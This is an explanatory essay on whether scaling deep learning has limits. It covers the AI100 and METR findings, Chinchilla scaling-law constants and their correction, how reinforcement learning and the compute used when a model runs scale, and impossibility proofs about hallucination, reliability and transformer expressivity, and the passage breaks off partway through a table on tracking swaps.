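# Limits to scaling deep learning, and how to tell when performance trends stop holding

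## The dispute and its terms

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on very large collections of data. These networks are programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Since about 2019, results have improved steadily while companies have spent more on them. Scaling means improving results by using more data, parameters or compute (arithmetic operations) with the same kind of method. Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go. Some expect current methods to reach and surpass human-level AI, while others think these methods lack abilities that no amount of spending will supply.

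Two findings from November 2026 seem to conflict. On 10 November, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report, and the press took it to mean that scaling is nearing its end. Five days earlier, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as a year before, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

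The AI100 panel claims less than the headlines suggest. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reprints the panel's twelve takeaways. The one on scaling is that more compute and data drove the main advances of the past five years, but the approach is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and compute used when a model is run. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new high-quality data is running short, that compute for the largest models costs too much, and that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel does not say in any of the twelve takeaways that progress is slowing. In the last one, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says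 to expect as many surprises in the next five if that pace holds.

The AI100 panel is describing inputs, while METR measured output at one company. Both can be right if Anthropic gets more from each unit of compute than it used to. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two sources also carry different weight, since AI100 offers the considered judgement of twelve experts and METR a noisy estimate from internal data. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call progress from better algorithms and longer reasoning "scaling". Answering that requires knowing how developers build a model.

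### How developers build a model

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect an enormous amount of text from the web, books and program code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on that prediction, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if *p* is 0.25, 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, and zero if *p* is 1. A procedure called gradient descent then finds the direction in which changing each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and geography this way, as far as they help it predict, without anyone programming them in.

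A pretrained model continues documents. If it is given a question, it may well reply with more questions, because many documents list one question after another. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers first and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second network trained to predict what people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can be much simpler, such as an answer key or a set of tests that the code must pass.

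Since late 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that every major general-purpose model had gone through such training by October 2025. They link it to that year's rise in scores from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions written by experts from many fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days. These gains came largely without bigger training runs. They were most striking where answers are easy to check, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning helps with work that is harder to grade.

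After that the weights stay fixed. The company copies them to its servers, and every user gets the same weights until the next release. A model working on a firm's accounts has those accounts in its input and can adapt to them there, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the weights, so the adaptation is lost when the session ends.

### Where the paradigm ends

People in this dispute refer to "the current paradigm" but seldom say what falls outside it. A workable definition is large neural networks that learn by gradient descent from huge datasets, then go through reinforcement learning, and then mostly run with fixed weights. Several later additions also fit this definition.

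Reasoning fits easily, since the chain of steps is more output from the same frozen network, and reinforcement learning was already part of the recipe. Memory files also fit. A model writes these notes to disk in one session and reads them in another, which preserves facts without changing the weights. Tools are a harder case. To search the web or run code, a model writes a line of text that calls the tool, then reads the result as new input. This doesn't require a different kind of training, but the program that multiplies two ten-digit numbers without error is not a neural network. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for decades that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside networks, counts such tools as a concession to his side, with some justification.

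A system whose weights kept changing as it worked would fall outside the recipe, and so would one that learned by something other than gradient descent. A borderline case would be a company that retrained its model every night on the day's transcripts. It would be using the same method on a shorter cycle, but its customers would have a system that learns from its work. It seems most natural to call this the same paradigm, though a critic who had predicted that models with fixed weights would never be enough could fairly object.

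Whether scaling will be enough depends on what counts as scaling. If the term covers only ever larger pretraining runs, the answer is arguably no already, since the AI100 panel describes a shift away from them and Bengio and colleagues credit the gains of 2025 to something else. The answer can hardly ever be no if the term covers anything that contains a neural network, because whatever fixes the next failure will also count as scaling. A forecast in either direction is therefore only worth checking if the forecaster named in advance the additions that would count as a change of method.

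### Three kinds of limit

When a critic points to something that AI systems cannot do, the failure by itself is compatible with three quite different claims.

A limit in principle is something a method cannot do no matter how many resources it has. For example, a printed road map cannot show this morning's traffic jam, even on a bigger sheet with finer ink, because the jam had not happened when the map was printed.

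A method faces a limit in practice when it could do a task, but only with more resources than anyone can supply. For example, one person could in principle empty an Olympic swimming pool with a teaspoon. The pool holds about 2.5 million litres, or 500 million spoonfuls, so at one spoonful every two seconds the job would take about 32 years without sleep.

A removable gap is an ability that a method currently lacks but that could be added without replacing the method. For example, a bicycle without a lamp is no good on a dark road, but adding a lamp fixes that.

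These claims require different kinds of evidence. Establishing a limit in principle takes a proof, or at least an argument from how the method works. A long list of failures is not enough, because the next model may succeed. Establishing a limit in practice takes a comparison of how fast the requirement and the supply grow, and what both cost. Such a limit can move, for example when chips become cheaper. Anyone who claims that a gap is removable needs to specify the addition that would close it and explain why the rest of the system could stay as it is. The AI100 panel's statement on data and compute claims a limit in practice, and citing it for anything stronger would be a mistake.

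A limit in principle always belongs to a particular method, and people often talk past each other because of this. A printed map can't show a traffic jam, but a driver who also has a radio can learn of it. One person will say that the radio has filled the gap in the map. Another will say that the map still can't report traffic and that the information comes from the radio. They agree on every fact and differ only in how they describe it. Much of the quarrel over tools and memory files is of this kind.

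### Three missing abilities

Critics most often name three things that present systems lack.

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same skill with less data or experience. Continual learning means acquiring and retaining new skills and knowledge during use, without losing old ones. A system that learns a new filing procedure but forgets the previous one does not meet this definition, nor does one that adapts within a session but starts from nothing the next day. Physical intelligence is the ability to perceive the material world, predict what will happen in it and act in it, as a driver or a plumber does.

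A system could have any one of sample efficiency, continual learning and embodiment without the other two, although writers often group them as "what humans have and AI lacks". A program that masters an unfamiliar board game from ten recorded matches, and is then frozen by its developers, is highly sample-efficient, but it learns nothing further in use and has no body. An online shop's recommendation system that updates itself every hour from millions of clicks, while keeping what it knew about older products, learns continually, but it needs a lot of data for each small adjustment and has no body. A warehouse robot might grip and stack boxes very well after the equivalent of centuries of practice in simulation, then work for years with fixed weights and learn nothing from the job.

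Progress on sample efficiency would probably help with the other two abilities. A new employee sees only a handful of examples of most tasks, so a system that could update its weights at work but needed a million examples each time would learn little on the job. Robots would also need less practice if they learned more from each attempt. Better robot hands, however, would not improve a model's memory. The three may also be different kinds of limits, so an argument that settles one may not apply to the others.

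### Who holds what

Many of the best-known statements date from 2025, and some of the speakers have shifted since. On the sceptical side:

- Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta and now the founder of his own company, holds that systems which learn by predicting text will not reach human-level intelligence, because text leaves out too much of the physical world. That is a limit in principle, though one on language models. The networks he would build instead also learn by gradient descent from large datasets, so he could be right while deep learning as a whole carries on.
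- Marcus thinks that neural networks alone will never generalise reliably beyond what they have seen. He alleges a limit in principle for pure networks, which becomes a removable gap for anyone willing to add symbolic machinery.
- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which enthusiasts of scaling like to cite. In 2025 he disappointed many of them by calling language models a dead end, since they imitate text where they ought to learn from their own experience. He too means a limit in principle.
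- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. He expects more compute to keep bringing gains, so his position is closest to a limit in practice, with an undiscovered idea on the other side of it.
- Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, put human-level AI about a decade away in October 2025 and listed several missing pieces, all of which he thought researchers could supply: removable gaps, then, but many of them. Within months he was writing that coding agents, about which he had been scathing, had begun to work.
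- Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed several of these people, regards the failure to learn on the job as the main reason why models do not replace more workers. He treats it as a removable gap that will take years to close.

On the other side:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees no limit in principle. Early in 2026 he suggested that models might do most work without learning on the job, and that developers would probably solve the problem soon in any case. In September he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Scripps News quotes him, which is hardly the request of someone who expects the pace to slacken by itself.
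- Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, ties the trends to what feeds them. If compute stops growing so fast, progress should slow, and this is at most a limit in practice.
- Scott Alexander, the essayist behind the blog Astral Codex Ten, alleges no particular limit. He grants that every exponential flattens eventually and answers that this tells nobody when the present one will.

A presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the discipline's main learned society, surveyed opinion in the wider field for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence. They answered within months of the first reasoning models, and some of them may answer differently now. The question also concerned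 a distant end point, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect performance trends to hold for years. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether a model with tools and a notebook is still a current approach.

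## How scaling laws work and where their returns diminish

Developers pay for very large training runs partly because they can forecast the result. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller runs that relates the loss to parameters, data or compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and revised Kaplan's result. They built a model called Chinchilla based on the revised law, which is now named after the model.

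### The formula and its constants

The Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss on text that the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from the runs. The term A/Nᵃ is the error due to the network's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The term B/Dᵇ is the error due to the finite amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain if both terms went to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different towns could follow "she was born in".

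E depends on the model's input. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) equates E with the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known, and proves that scale cannot remove it. Extra context can remove it, though. For example, if the input includes the woman's CV, the model no longer has to guess the name of the town.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get Hoffmann's raw data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart and used them to re-estimate the formula's constants.

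| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The published constants fit the data points poorly, and their error bars were so narrow that Hoffmann's group would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. One of the group's lead authors later confirmed that this happened because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit.

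The main advice from Hoffmann's group still holds after the constants are corrected. Kaplan's group had recommended spending most extra compute on a bigger network, but Hoffmann's group found that tokens should double whenever parameters double, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty constants implied 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones give about 20, in line with the group's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) addresses the concern that the original paper was unclear about how it counted parameters, and finds that the key results hold under all three plausible ways of counting.

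Newer fits have mostly shown that the individual constants mean little outside the experiment that produced them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to models trained on Wikipedia and gets a value for the constant A of about 4.3 million under one experimental design and 239 under another. If parameters and tokens always rise together in an experiment, nobody can separate their effects afterwards. Very different constants will then fit the same points but give different predictions at other ratios of tokens to parameters.

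### What it costs to halve the loss

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). With the corrected constants, A/Nᵃ is 0.081 and B/Dᵇ is 0.075. The reducible loss is therefore about 0.157, added to an irreducible loss of 1.817.

Suppose a developer wants to halve that reducible part. Halving A/Nᵃ takes 2^(1/0.348), or about 7.3 times the parameters. Halving B/Dᵇ takes 2^(1/0.366), or about 6.7 times the tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it has to grow by a factor of 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49.

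Halving the reducible loss a second time requires another 49-fold increase in compute, for a total of about 2,400 times the original. Ten halvings require about 8 × 10¹⁶ times the original compute and a model with some 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters. A developer who could multiply compute by five every year would need 24 years to reach that amount. The first halving lowers the loss by 0.078, and the tenth lowers it by 0.00015. The model's geometric mean probability for the correct next token starts at 13.9%, reaches 15.0% after one halving and can never exceed 16.2%.

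The factor of 49 is uncertain. Moving both exponents by one standard error gives anything from 40 to about 60, and the faulty 2022 constants give 88. Kaplan's law had no floor on the loss, and with its compute exponent of 0.05, halving the whole loss takes about a million times the compute.

People usually plot such laws on logarithmic axes, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Taking logarithms of the corrected law along its most efficient path gives

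log(L − E) = constant − 0.178 × log(compute)

Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, reducible loss follows a straight line, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what is left. Returns diminish all along this line, because each further third takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The same line can therefore be cited as evidence of steady progress or of diminishing returns. Loss has fallen steadily over the years because spending rose exponentially. Only a change in the slope would be evidence that the law had failed.

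### Why the law holds at all

The exponent matters more than any other constant. If it were half as large, halving the reducible loss would take 49², or about 2,400, times the compute instead of 49 times. Researchers disagree about what determines the exponent.

An older explanation attributes scaling laws to the geometry of data. Photographs of a face contain millions of numbers but vary in only a few ways, such as angle, light and expression, so they lie on a surface (a "manifold") with few dimensions. A network has to approximate a function on that surface. Halving the gap between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a plane and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Error therefore falls as a power of the resources, and Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived an exponent of about 4/d. The explanation's main weakness is that d is hard to determine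 for language.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replace it with two quantities that they can measure:

- Words further back in a text help less in predicting the next one. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, as 1/n^β.
- A longer context still reduces uncertainty about the next token, and the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as 1/n^γ.

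A model can exploit a correlation only if it is larger than the sampling noise, which is about 1/√P for P training tokens. More data therefore lets the model use words from further back, out to a distance that grows as P^(1/2β). Putting this distance into the uncertainty formula gives a loss that falls with exponent γ/2β. For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and the loss curves matched both predictions without any adjustment. This is the strongest result of its kind so far, but it covers distances of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models read a hundred thousand or more.

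*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a rival explanation, which attributes the exponent to the network. A model represents each token with a few thousand numbers (its width, m) but has to represent far more concepts, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When many directions share an m-dimensional space, even the best arrangement leaves overlaps of about 1/√m between them. The resulting error scales with the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m for a wide range of concept frequencies. In four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1.

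Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this to depth and training time. They get exponents of one third for both parameters and data and one sixth for compute, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. On this view, better data or design can lower the scaling line for present models but can't change its slope. Halving the coefficient would still reduce loss as much as a 64-fold increase in compute, but a developer gets that gain only once. Their formula fits Chinchilla and a more recent family of models well. However, they fixed the exponents before most of these fits, and one third is hard to distinguish from 0.35 over the available range.

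Predictions based on the statistics of language put the data exponent at 0.14 to 0.19, while one based on the network puts it at 0.33. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values describe early training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and that 0.33 describes later training. They may be right, but nobody has tested this at commercial scale. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, derive an exponential law for training steps, where Liu and Gore derive a power law. It seems fair to treat the scaling law as a well-established observation whose explanation is still open.

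### Where the law should fail

In 2020, Kaplan's group found that their formula for compute contradicted their formula for data at around a trillion parameters, so at least one had to fail by then. The contradiction came from their advice to add data slowly, and it does not arise in the Chinchilla law.

The newer theories give conditions under which scaling trends should change. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their exponent to stop holding once the distance over which a model can exploit correlations reaches its context length. In their Wikipedia data, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, which should change the slope for larger datasets. Liu and colleagues write that scaling by width "is reaching its limits", meaning that it is inefficient, and they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

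Majumdar's version of the law uses the larger of the two error terms instead of their sum, so a developer who runs short of data gains nothing from more parameters. Under Chinchilla's formula, which adds the terms, more parameters still help, but with data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network would remove only 52% of the reducible loss. Liu and Gore, however, think that training steps matter more than fresh tokens, and that a developer with enough good and varied text could train on it again.

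None of these theories gives an amount of compute at which the best current models should depart from the scaling trend. Some proofs show that such networks cannot solve particular problems, but these results don't apply to the average loss.

Some scaling curves bend in practice. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, proposes a formula for these curves that joins several power laws end to end. Each break adds three constants, which set its location, the change in slope and how sharp that change is. The formula fits many curves that a single power law misses, including some on which performance gets worse before it gets better. It also implies that extrapolation can't predict a sharp break beyond the largest model trained so far, because the existing points show no sign of it.

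### From loss to useful work

Customers want working code and correct answers, not a lower loss. A model's loss is only loosely related to its performance on these tasks, so either can improve without a comparable improvement in the other.

A small improvement in loss can produce a large jump in a benchmark score. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 36%. Loss can also fall without the score changing. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with algebra, so a model may get better at predicting recipes and page footers without getting better at solving equations.

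In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. However, this is a single success that the company reported itself, on tasks it chose. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results in 2025 and found that scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

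In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how high the best models score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve for the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of compute. The curves are S-shaped and flatten towards a ceiling. At 10²⁴ operations, a little under twice what Chinchilla used, the fitted score is 83% on following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

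On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models predicted the next period's scores to within two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same pretraining compute. However, the periods were mostly three months long, so the forecasts were short-range. Knowing the compute also helped only modestly, since the S-curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute.

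Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that follows pretraining. Before this later training, models pretrained with more compute quite often scored lower than models pretrained with less. On tests of knowledge, pretrained models were already close to the best achievable score, but in mathematics they were far below it. Pretraining compute therefore mostly increases a model's potential, and how much of that potential shows up in its scores depends on later training.

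### Compute for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. Every hundred training steps they measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back. This curve fitted best:

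share of the achievable gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s is the steepness. At a steepness of 2, roughly that of the study's best recipe, ScaleRL, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice M, 94% at four times M and 99% at ten times M, after which more compute adds almost nothing. Halving the remaining gap takes 49 times the compute in pretraining, but only about 1.4 times in a reinforcement learning run near its ceiling. That ceiling may be low, though, and for ScaleRL it was a pass rate of 61%.

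Many things can move this ceiling, which makes it less clear that it counts as a limit. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Larger batches also raised it, as did increasing the model's output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues were estimating the ceiling for a particular recipe, model and set of problems. Some flattening is also inevitable because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and a harder set of problems would give a new curve.

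The forecasts are also shorter than in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, a twofold extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) shows mathematically that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can both approximate the same learning process over a limited range. In the paper's experiments, how well either one predicted later results depended on the training data and the task. An S-curve fitted to a short stretch of training is therefore weak evidence that performance will level off where the curve does.

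Cheng and colleagues also studied whether the training gives a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use the right one more often. They compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that the model was mostly concentrating on what it could already do. Still, about 13% of the later solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Some of those strategies may not be new, since 16 attempts could miss a rare one.

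Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on the range of problems the model could solve. In mathematics, the trained model was usually better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when both had 1,024 attempts. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, where the original rarely succeeded, training raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The mathematics result supports the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, but the BoxNet result is harder to explain on that view.

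### Compute at the time of use

A model can also use more compute on each question, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by trying many times. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p were 3.8% on every problem, a thousand attempts would make success practically certain. The original model averaged 3.8% on BoxNet but solved only 34% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, because it had a fair chance on some problems and practically none on most, where more attempts help little. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the attempts, which is easy for code with tests and hard for legal advice.

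Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the best-known case that both newer kinds of scaling need large increases in compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Scores on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, whether it was spent on reinforcement learning or on answering, but the slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep. By his reading, raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times the compute when answering, or about 10,000 times the compute in reinforcement learning. He estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

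Ord's explanation is that a model learns very little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction on every token, but in the ScaleRL experiments it could write more than 14,000 tokens and then receive a single mark, right or wrong.

This didn't matter while reinforcement learning was a small share of the cost of training. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. On Ord's account, the rapid gains of 2025 came from the cheap part of this curve. He adds that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer answers. A developer pays for training once and can spread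 that cost over billions of queries, but pays for longer answers on every query.

In its reply, Epoch AI, the research institute where Besiroglu and colleagues did their replication, accepted the framing but disputed how long the burden lasts. It mainly argued that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls fast. In an analysis of prices in 2025, it had found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. It also objected that there is little public data on reinforcement learning.

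The second objection looks right. Ord's slopes come from one company's charts of one model on one competition, and ScaleRL shows that better recipes can raise both the efficiency and the ceiling. Extrapolating from such charts over a factor of a million is not much better than guessing. The argument about falling prices is less decisive, since it concerns levels of ability that some model has already reached. If each new level takes ten times as many tokens per task as the last, and the cost of a given level falls tenfold a year, customers wait about a year for a new ability to become as cheap as the old one was. But the developer that wants to reach the next level first still has to pay the full price.

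## What the impossibility proofs show

Several papers claim to prove limits on what scaling can achieve. A valid proof would establish such a limit in principle, but only for systems that meet its assumptions, and some of these assumptions differ greatly from how people build or use AI.

### Errors that no model can avoid

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) made the most sweeping claim, arguing that every language model must hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements, on some inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) puts this result first in a general argument that scaling has limits.

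The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It lists all models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the true answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the construction returns to each model infinitely often, with a new question each time, every model gets infinitely many wrong. Mohsin and colleagues' proof of this stronger version has an indexing error that makes it visit each model only once. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger version correctly in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

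The proof assumes only that a model is a computer program that answers every question, which is true of all deployed models, whatever their size or design. The argument depends entirely on its definition of truth, which is constructed solely to contradict the models and has no connection to medicine, history or anything else that people ask about.

Mohsin and colleagues also prove a version for a more natural question, whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model erred on only finitely many programs, someone could put the right answers for those programs in a table, consult the table first and the model otherwise, and so do what Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore err on infinitely many programs. However, the theorem assumes the model must answer yes or no, so it doesn't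 cover a model that may reply "I don't know".

Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many, but users encounter an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. Their theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language, so the amount of data required could be far more than exists. Neither result predicts how often a particular model will be wrong.

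Another of Mohsin and colleagues' theorems matters more in practice. A model can only memorise facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of a million obscure people, one at a time, so the number of training examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. This is a good reason to let a model look such facts up.

### Missing information and accumulating mistakes

Majumdar, whose scaling law has a floor that no amount of scale removes, also derives a ceiling on reliability:

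R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the input removes. Suppose a user asks which of eight equally likely meeting rooms a colleague has booked. The uncertainty is three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify the room. If each floor has two rooms and the input gives the floor, it removes two of the three bits. R* is then two thirds, and no model of any size can name the right room more than half of the time. If the model can also read the booking calendar, R* rises to one.

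The proof rests on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message cannot add information about something outside it. This applies to every model, and to a human assistant given the same message. In arithmetic, formal proof and fully specified programming, the input determines the answer, so R* is one and the theorem imposes no ceiling. For other tasks, Majumdar separates missing information that somebody could supply from matters of taste, which no information would settle. His survey of benchmarks fits this division. The top scores that had levelled off in mathematics were near-perfect, while those on most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum.

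Majumdar also bounds the chance of completing a long output without a fatal mistake. If each of L tokens has at least a probability ε of ruining the answer, the chance of success is at most e^(−εL). When ε is one in a thousand, this limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun has used an informal version of this argument against language models for years. The argument assumes that later tokens never undo a mistake, but reasoning models often go back and correct mistakes, and users care only about the final answer. Majumdar proves that a checker which corrects errors along the way makes the chance of success fall more slowly with length. He expects this to work well for code, where most errors show up close to where they occur, and badly for poetry.

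### The syllogism argument

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) claim a limit on logical reasoning in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. They study syllogisms, which use three terms and draw a conclusion from two premises, such as "all lawyers are graduates, no graduates are infants, so no lawyers are infants". Of the 256 possible forms, 24 are valid. They define a system as reasoning at the symbolic level if it recognises every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

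They argue for this limit but don't formally prove it. Part of their argument is that a language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 100%. Traditional logic allows both "all A are C" and "some A are C" to follow from "all A are B" and "all B are C", and the model can't give each conclusion 100%. But the probability of a word is not a degree of belief in the sentence. A model can write both conclusions, or answer yes to each when a user asks about them separately.

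The rest of the argument concerns networks that learn to map premises straight to conclusions. Training a network to recognise objects rewards it for filling in missing parts, but a valid deduction can't add anything to its premises. Dong and colleagues demonstrate this conflict with Euler Net, an image network that takes each premise as a pair of circles. It sometimes completed half-drawn circles and then drew conclusions about them. Euler Net had scored 99.8% on its original tests but only 56% on randomly drawn circles. Repeated retraining on its own errors raised the second score to 97.8%, but it scored only 76% on a new set of syllogisms built from dictionary terms. These results show that a high score on one test set may not carry over to another. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which have little in common with Euler Net beyond gradient descent.

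Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms in four wordings. With random strings of letters as terms, it judged every form correctly but gave wrong explanations for 25 of them. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes such explanations as incorrect diagrams. The group argues that the explanations can never improve because training stops once accuracy reaches 100%. That seems wrong, because gradient descent lowers the loss, which is still above zero when a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%. Developers could also grade the diagrams. In the group's own tests, the best share of forms with both a correct decision and a correct explanation rose from 46.9% for GPT-3.5 to 82.4% for GPT-4o and 93.4% for GPT-5.

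### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The most solid proofs concern the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions and transforms it. A longer input adds positions but not layers.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits with constant depth, gates that can take majority votes, and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Researchers prove this limit by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole stack also has constant depth.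 They assume that numerical precision grows at most with the logarithm of the input length, which is generous to real models.

Tracking swaps is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Put coins numbered 1 to 5 in cups A to E and swap the contents of two cups at a time:

| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap A and B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
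| Swap B and C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap A and E | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
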